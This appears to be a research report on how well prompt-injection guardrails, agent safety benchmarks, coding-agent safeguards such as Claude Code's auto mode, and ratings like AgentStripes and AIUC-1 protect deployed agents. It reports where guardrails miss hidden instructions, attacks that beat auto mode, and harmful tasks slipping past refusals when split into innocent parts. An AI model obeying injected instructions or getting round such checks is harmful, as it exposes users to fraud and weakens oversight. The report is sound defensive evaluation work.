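Guardrail developers may train their products on the same public collections of attacks that testers use. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the highest share of any guardrail tested, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

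Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score lower on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well. The last two columns of this table correct for the difference, using estimates based on Young's figures and the assumption that each guardrail handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

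| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

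The 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B almost disappears. But the three guardrails that did best on public prompts did lose about half to two-thirds of their detection rate, and Qwen3Guard fell from first place to fifth.

Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed. The new prompts were both unfamiliar and subtler than the public ones, so the results can't show how much each difference mattered, or whether any developer had trained on the public prompts.

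*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) separates the two effects better. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained research detectors on a group of public datasets, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. The usual method of holding back a few examples from every dataset overstated, by 8 to 16.5 percentage points, how well the detectors could rank attacks above harmless text.

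The likely reason is that each dataset has its own style, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can do well by recognising the dataset. One dataset consists of harmless business emails from Enron. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The company with the email agent would get about 320 false alarms a year at the lower rate and about 7,000 at the higher one.

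### Tests that disagree

Independent testers can reach very different scores for the same guardrail. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 78% of harmful prompts in Young's test but 34.5% in *Safety-Flag* (2026). In both tests, Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed at least half of the harmful material and rarely raised false alarms. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guardrails, found that ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. *TRACE* covers AI models' reasoning and answers as well as users' prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The testers may also have set different thresholds, the scores above which a guardrail raises an alarm.

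An overall score can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in outside material, the kind of attack that threatens the email agent. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the hidden instructions. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text, so its alerts have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

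*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no type of detector was best on every test set. A simple word-based method was competitive with much more complex models on one of the harder sets.

Vendors' own comparisons are even harder to reconcile:

| Tester | Its own product | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI | 96.5% | 87.2% | 83.9% |
| GuardionAI | 84.6% | 5.7% | 27.9% |

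The DKnownAI detection rates come from *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. In each comparison, the vendor's own product ranked first. Li and colleagues included requests for hateful or violent material and counted an alert from any of AWS's content filters as a detection, whereas GuardionAI tested for prompt injection. The AWS product's false-alarm rate was 10.2% in one comparison and 0.3% in the other, so the settings or the harmless examples probably differed too.

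### Benchmarks for whole agents

Standard safety benchmarks for agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four of them on up to 22 AI models. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows injected instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

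Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) and the second-worst on InjecAgent (0.32). On R-Judge, it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that called every record unsafe would score 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

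The results also depended on which models were compared. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, there was almost no correlation (+0.02).

Naik and colleagues, who proposed the AgentStripes scale, cite the audit as a reason not to treat safety scores as stable properties of an agent. A score depends on the agent, the tasks and the scoring rule, and a high rank may depend on which other models the tester included. Benchmarks can still be informative. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with results on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. But a buyer can't substitute one benchmark for another. The audit is only indirect evidence on guardrails because it rated the models behind agents, and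 it ran each model only once per benchmark.

### Safeguards switched on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all using the same AI model, with and without their built-in safeguards. The researchers planted attacks in programming tasks that an agent could complete without the attack succeeding, and ran each combination of task, agent and setting ten times. The table's fourth column is calculated from their counts.

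| Safeguard | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Share prevented | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 99% | −24.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 97% | +5.2 |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 51% | +0.3 |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 49% | −1.5 |
| Limits on outside tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 34% | +0.5 |
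| Prompt-injection filter | 26.7% | 23.3% | 13% | −1.9 |

The filter did worst, but Zhu and colleagues could switch it on and off in only one agent. Attacks passed 16 of 60 checks without it and 14 of 60 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list of forbidden commands prevented nearly all the attacks. It also raised task success, because some of those attacks would have spoiled the agent's work.

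The products behind these averages differed widely. Limits on file locations cut attack success from 100% to zero in OpenAI's Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues also tested a setting that marks a project as untrusted. Google's Gemini CLI refused to start under that setting, which prevented every attack but also kept it from completing any tasks.

A filter can also be effective but too disruptive to use. In one agent tested for *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but the agent's task success rate when not under attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Many companies would switch such a filter off.

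Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on instructions that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to their different workloads and don't regard the results as contradictory. Anthropic's figure is based on 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for actions like those could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, so both miss rates may be out of date.

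Even a guardrail that misses many attacks can be better than what it replaces. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. Still, the result should concern a company that relies on staff to approve its agent's payments.

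### What a clean test proves

If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no successful attacks in *n* independent trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 3/*n*. For 5,000 trials without a successful attack, the bound is 0.06%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

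Repeated runs of the same attack may not be independent. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against its newest models in auto mode. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If every run of a scenario tends to end the same way, there were effectively 72 trials, and the bound is about 4%.

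The result also provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds. Without any permission checks, attacks succeeded against the newest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, would love to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that later that month a researcher named Rehberger published an attack that succeeded in three of five runs against one of the same models in auto mode. Five runs are too few to estimate the attack's success rate, since the 95% interval spans about 15% to 95%. But they show that the 72 scenarios didn't represent every attack, and a determined attacker will look for the kinds that a test left out.

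Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100) and 55% over the 40 hostile emails the company receives in a year. This calculation doesn't apply if one attack in 50 always works and the rest never do, because resending a failed email wouldn't help the attacker. Testers can tell these cases apart by running each attack several times.

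### From the test to the deployment

Several things can change between a published test and a working agent:

- **The model.** Fomin's detectors read signals inside an AI model. A detector built on one model caught 98.9% of a set of injected instructions, and one built on another model caught none.
- **The tools.** Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard can't process descriptions of an agent's tools, so Fomin couldn't test them on attacks that use tools. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that some guardrails show promise against prompt injection but that critical gaps remain in protecting calls to tools.
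- **The permissions.** When Zhu and colleagues let agents act without approval, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. They also found that about half of the safeguards they could confirm across 40 coding agents were off unless the user switched them on.
- **The language.** Young used only English prompts and cites research showing that guardrails do worse in other languages. This matters to a company with foreign suppliers.
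- **The threshold and instructions.** In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a new threshold raised one detector's detection rate from 63.8% to 86.8%, with slightly more false alarms. Young found that rewording the instructions given to ShieldGemma 2B moved its accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%.

The company can avoid most of these problems by testing the filter in its own agent, with its own emails and settings, and repeating the test after each change. But even if the filter raises no false alarms in a small test of 300 ordinary emails, its false-alarm rate could still be 1%, or 400 false alarms a year.

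### Marked and unmarked guardrails

None of these studies compares guardrails that have a certificate, maturity level or badge with guardrails that don't, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The likelihood ratio of any such mark is therefore unknown for guardrails.

Existing tests cover too few guardrails to settle the question, even if we looked up which ones have a mark. Suppose five of ten guardrails have a mark, and four of those five are effective, compared with two of the other five. Even if the mark were unrelated to effectiveness, a result at least this favourable to it would occur 26% of the time.

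The answer would also depend on the test. Suppose only the three guardrails that did best on Young's public prompts had a certification mark. By the estimates above, they detected an average of 86% of attacks in the public set, compared with 44% for the other six guardrails with separate results for public and new prompts. On the new prompts, the averages were 37% and 31%, so the mark would indicate much better detection on the public prompts but only slightly better detection on the new ones.

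A better study would test several dozen guardrails inside the same agents, using attacks the guardrails' developers hadn't seen, with each guardrail set to the same false-alarm rate. It should also report separately on ratings and certifications whose issuers run attacks themselves, as AIUC-1's do in simulations, because there is the clearest reason to expect those to predict the results.

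## Do ratings designed for AI agents measure protection better?

A vendor can pass an audit under SOC 2 or either of the two main ISO standards without measuring how many hostile emails its filter stops. Ratings and certifications designed for AI agents might do better, because they can directly address prompt injection, forged payments and agents that never stop. AgentStripes rates the safeguards built into one release of an agent. AIUC-1 certifies a vendor's agent after an audit and simulated attacks.

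### How AgentStripes sets a level

Naik and colleagues list 40 capabilities that an agent should have. One of them, "Runs bounded", means that the agent can't keep going without a limit on steps, time or money. An assessor rates each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately records how good the evidence is. Documentation earns a credit of 0.50, code 0.70 and the developer's own test runs 0.85. A published set of tests that anyone can rerun earns 0.95, and tests by the assessor or an independent party earn 1. Each capability also has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much harm a weakness in it could cause. The formula is

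score = 100 × sum of (weight × rating ÷ 3 × credit) ÷ sum of weights

Here is a simplified rating of the email agent, with invented ratings and only six capabilities:

| Capability | Weight | Rating | Evidence (credit) | Weight × rating ÷ 3 × credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs bounded | 3 | 3 | Code (0.70) | 2.10 |
| Consequential actions controlled | 3 | 2 | Code (0.70) | 1.40 |
| Untrusted input separated | 3 | 1 | Code (0.70) | 0.70 |
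| Runs traceable | 2 | 3 | Code (0.70) | 1.40 |
| Limits documented | 2 | 2 | Documentation (0.50) | 0.67 |
| Purpose documented | 1 | 3 | Documentation (0.50) | 0.50 |

The last column adds up to 6.77 and the weights add up to 14, so the score is 48. An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points, so this agent would get three based on the score alone.

The agent gets only one stripe because its weak handling of untrusted text, such as the contents of an invoice, fails the safety gate. This gate limits an agent to one stripe if any of up to six critical capabilities is rated below 2, whatever its other ratings. OpenSSF Scorecard has no such rule, so reviewing every change can make up for eight open flaws in a repository's score.

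If the developer raises the weak rating to 2 and the capabilities missing from the table are all good enough, the score rises to 53. That is enough for four stripes, but the agent gets two, because a demonstration gate caps every agent at two stripes until somebody has shown its safety behaviours in actual runs. Once the developer's own runs show all of them, the agent gets four stripes. The seventh and last stripe requires independent testing.

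A good rating can still overstate how well an agent resists attack. Under the rules Naik and colleagues tried out, an agent could earn a 2 for "Untrusted input separated" by passing the invoice to the model as data, separate from the model's instructions. But hidden instructions always arrive as data, and the model may still obey them. Under a stricter, revised rule, an agent that has read untrusted text earns a 2 only if it must get approval for important actions or keep to a list of permitted actions fixed before it read the text. The email agent that follows instructions in an invoice to change a supplier's bank details, and then pays the new account, would fail this rule.

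The demonstration gate also has weaknesses. The agent must face at least 20 injected instructions that its developer has not seen, five times each, without ever taking a consequential action because of them. By the 3/*n* rule, similar attacks could still succeed up to 15% of the time, and repeating each attack five times may not lower that limit much. At that rate, 40 hostile emails a year would lead to six false payments, more than twice what the company expects with no filter. The attacks also seem unlikely to stay secret for long, because the developer performs the runs for the third and fourth stripes, although the assessor reruns a random sample.

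### The trial on 30 repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. Three language-model judges read a selection of each repository's documentation and code. Nobody ran the agents, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two, so the rating doesn't help a buyer choose among those 17.

The other 12 levels remained undecided, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. In each case, the judges could not decide because they needed material that was in the repository but not among the files they were given. They saw a median of 11 files, from folders that held a median of about 134.

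When a second panel of judges rated the same files, 27 of the 30 levels came out the same. In an earlier comparison, where most of the files were also different, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. A difference between two agents' levels may therefore come from which files the judges read. Naik and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing these results, since none of the other agent maturity models they examined includes figures on how often repeat ratings give the same level.

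The judges also had trouble agreeing on which agents fell short in separating untrusted input, the capability that matters most for the email agent. Their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for control of consequential actions. All the judges came from one family of AI models, so even their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes.

The levels also depend heavily on the choice of thresholds. If the safety gate required a rating of 1 instead of 2, 13 of the 30 levels would change. Naik and colleagues set this threshold by their own judgement, without outside experts. After seeing the first results, they also changed how the gates treat missing evidence. Under the old rules, 26 agents had one stripe and four had two.

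Three of the repositories were frameworks that fell short on safety only because they left one of their own safeguards switched off. LangGraph didn't require approval for actions, Agno set no step limit, and OpenAI's agent framework didn't run code in a sandbox. A company that builds its agent on one of these frameworks and switches the safeguard on could have a safer agent than the framework's single stripe suggests.

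### A study that could test the levels

The trial didn't compare levels with failures or harm, and Naik and colleagues warn that nobody can yet say that more stripes mean fewer failures. They propose a study that would test this by fixing the rules in advance and drawing a new sample of releases. Human experts would rate these releases alongside judges from at least two AI companies. Testers who didn't know the levels would then attack the agents and break their tools and network connections.

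The study makes two main predictions about behaviour. The first is that agents with higher scores will fail less often when tools and connections break, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in absolute value. The second is that agents that fail the safety gate will have a violation rate under attack at least ten percentage points higher than agents with similar scores that pass it.

The second prediction is the better test of the gates because it concerns what they add to the score, but testing it could require a very large sample. If violation rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between agents, the study would need about 63 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. In the trial, only one release in 30 clearly passed the safety gate. At that rate, researchers would have to rate about 1,900 releases to find 63 that pass. If the three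 agents left between one and two stripes would also have passed, the number falls to about 470.

Naik and colleagues would include real incidents where they can get the data. Without incident data, a positive result would show only that the levels predict how each release behaves in tests. Buyers would still have to account for their own settings.

### Benchmark results and expert opinion

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a prototype scale for rating a product's behaviour instead of its safeguards, called the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. Naik and colleagues describe it as using benchmark results to grade a product from R0 to R5 for each task it supports. The email agent could therefore have one level for reading invoices and another for making payments.

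The ladder gets closer to measuring protection in one respect, because it would count an approval step only if the step changed a benchmark result. AgentStripes gives credit for an approval step that exists in the code, even if staff could approve every request without reading it. But the ladder also depends on having the right benchmark, and standard safety benchmarks for agents can rank the same models quite differently. Developers also can't tell from a poor result which safeguard to fix, whereas AgentStripes lists an improvement for every capability.

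Researchers have at least compared another framework, CLEAR, with an outside judgement. CLEAR combines an agent's cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability into one score. Fifteen people who lead agent deployments at companies judged how ready the agents were for deployment. Naik and colleagues report that these judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with the CLEAR score and 0.41 with accuracy alone.

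So CLEAR captures much of what experienced people look for, but they may not be looking for safety. Two of the five things it measures are cost and speed, which deployment leads presumably care about. They could call an invoice agent ready because it is cheap, fast and accurate, without knowing that it obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as they were when they recommended requiring symbols in passwords. To find out whether CLEAR predicts harm, someone would have to follow the agents after deployment and count what went wrong.

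### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is already on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote it, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC describes its current procedure in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls. AIUC itself tests the agent, reviews the material and issues the certificate.

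Schellman, one of the auditors, says AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the agent in production, and the audit comes last. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of audit, covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor of customer-service agents, the process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, with new tests at least every three months.

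The release of 15 July 2026 covers several things that the company with the email agent would want to know:

| Buyer's question | What AIUC-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Does the agent obey hidden instructions? | Attack tests at least every quarter, including prompt injection |
| Can it make payments it shouldn't? | Approved tools only, with caps on transactions, and outside tests of tool calls at least every three months |
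| Does a person approve sensitive actions? | Human approval, as a supplemental control |
| How often does the input filter make mistakes? | Periodic checks of missed attacks and false alarms, as a supplemental control |
| Could it leak passwords or keys? | Safeguards for inputs, logs, stored credentials and generated code |

Vendors must also steer generated code towards secure patterns, for instance by checking that a package exists before the agent recommends it. This requirement is mainly for agents that write software.

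These requirements are much closer to the buyer's questions than anything in SOC 2. However, the filing gives no pass mark, such as a share of attacks that every agent must withstand. AIUC may well apply one when it decides whether to certify an agent, and a buyer should ask what it is. In the same filing, AIUC advises banks to record the acceptance criteria for their AI tests along with the findings.

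Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That is a substantial number, but the attacks have to cover false answers, data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe tool calls as well as prompt injection. If 1,000 of them were injections and none succeeded, similar injections could still succeed up to 0.3% of the time. That would be an excellent result for the email agent, provided its attackers used similar methods.

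### Who has the certificate

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers deploy them. Recraft (2025) announced in December that it was the first AI image-generation company with an AIUC-1 certificate. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, found in August that the coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to its security page.

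Cursor's page also lists SOC 2 and two ISO certificates, with the documents available on request. AIUC-1 and these three probably share some evidence, since their auditors can look at the same access rules and change records. The other three are least likely to duplicate AIUC-1's attack tests.

These companies also differ a lot from one another. An image generator that never connects to a payment system faces different attacks than a coding tool that can run commands, so the same certificate could predict more about one than about the other.

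### Scope and updates

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which agent to submit. For example, a vendor could certify a version of its invoice agent that only reads invoices, then sell a version that also pays them.

In its later filing to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives a good definition of the wider system around an agent: the model, prompts, tools, permissions, human oversight and the environment the agent runs in. AIUC also lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, such as a new model or an altered guardrail. A certificate that named all these parts, and lapsed for any part that changed, would resolve most of Zeltser's objection.

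Agents change often, and if a vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, AIUC might not attack the new version for almost three months. The vendor does have to test significant changes itself. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

Even a precise certificate wouldn't cover the customer's own mistakes. AIUC says a provider's certificates don't show whether a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use. Likewise, a certificate wouldn't show that the company lets PDF invoices bypass its filter.

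### Who bears the losses

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, another critic, has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also helps fix gaps, which adds another conflict because it then tests an agent that its own staff helped prepare. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so the outside audit has the usual issuer-pays problem.

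AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly. If so, it would have a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks. But *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, plus a contingent commission, which usually depends on how profitable the policies are.

The difference could be large. Suppose a weak agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million claim, and its vendor pays a premium of $50,000. A company that had to pay the claim itself would expect to pay $100,000 in claims, twice the premium, and should refuse the business. A company that earned a $7,500 commission, plus a $2,500 bonus in years without a large claim, would risk only the bonus, an expected loss of $250.

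These figures are invented and leave out long-term effects. An insurer that paid several such claims would probably end the partnership, which could cost AIUC far more than a year's bonus. Still, the strength of AIUC's reply depends on the contract, and the reply applies only to certified agents that are also insured. A buyer could ask how much of each claim AIUC pays.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If its simulations miss one kind of injection, they will miss it in every agent they test, much as about 80 evaluations missed the same flaw in Infineon's chips.

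### What pass rates would and wouldn't show

AIUC's filing has no figures on how many applicants fail, how many attacks certified agents let through, or how many insurance claims follow. These figures would help buyers, but the pass rate alone could mislead them because AIUC helps vendors improve before it tests them.

In a hypothetical example, two issuers each receive 100 agents, 40 of which already resist attacks well. The first issuer helps fix 30 of the 60 weak agents and wrongly passes 20 of the remaining 30. The second fixes none and wrongly passes 50 of the 60. Each issues 90 certificates. Among the first issuer's certified agents, 70 of 90 (78%) resist attacks well, compared with 40 of 90 (44%) for the second.

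To tell these issuers apart, a buyer would need results from tests run before and after the preparation, using attacks the vendors hadn't seen. Comparing later incidents involving certified agents with those involving similar uncertified ones would also help. A handful of claims among well-known customers would not be enough, since claims are rare even for ordinary company security.

Another limit of AIUC-1 is that AIUC tests the whole agent, so a good result doesn't show which safeguard stopped the attacks. Most of the resistance may come from the model itself, as in the tests of Claude Code's auto mode. That may not matter to somebody buying the agent, but somebody buying its filter for a different agent would also need results with the filter switched off.

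### What no certifier can do

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that some uncertainty about agents' safety will remain however good the tests become. They consider agents that can ask a computer to run any program, and call an agent unsafe if it ever asks for a dangerous one. They don't specify which programs are dangerous. Their proof requires only that at least one is, and that every other program that behaves in exactly the same way is too.

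The proof uses a simple agent. It runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. So the agent is safe only if the harmless program runs forever. The harmless program might search for an exception to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. To certify the agent, somebody would then have to prove the conjecture.

A certifier that never approves an unsafe agent must leave some safe agents without a certificate. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a certifier never approved an unsafe agent and eventually approved every safe one. We could take any harmless program, build an agent that runs it and does something unsafe if it finishes, and then start both the program and the certification. Either we would see the program finish, or the certifier would eventually approve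 the agent, which would tell us that the program never finishes. Turing's proof rules out any such test.

Real computers have limited memory and time, and under those limits a program could answer the question. Franco and Gershenson show that finding the answer is still impractical in general, even if the certifier has a full description of the agent. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving such problems can need exponentially more time as the problem grows.

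They also show that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a company that connects two certified agents can't assume that the combined system would also qualify for certification. In one experiment they cite, AI models produced vulnerable code in 3% of trials when working alone and in 43% when combined. In another, models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but only about 6% to 17% when it had been split into innocent-looking parts.

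A certificate can still be good evidence that an agent is safe. The proof rules out a certifier that approves every safe agent and no unsafe one, but not one that approves 90% of the safe agents on the market and 10% of the unsafe ones, whose certificate would have a likelihood ratio of 9. The proof also depends on considering every agent that anyone could build, including those designed to defeat analysis, but a buyer usually chooses among a few products built in similar ways. Tests on some of them may well provide evidence about the rest.

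A certifier could also avoid the problem by approving only agents that cannot run code and that send every payment through a separate program. The program would refuse to pay any account not on a list the agent cannot change. Nobody would need to predict what the agent will do, because the program only has to check each account against the list. This certifier would reject many safe agents, including some that update suppliers' bank details correctly. Its approval would also cover only the risk of payments to unlisted accounts, so an attacker could still trick an approved agent into paying a genuine supplier twice.
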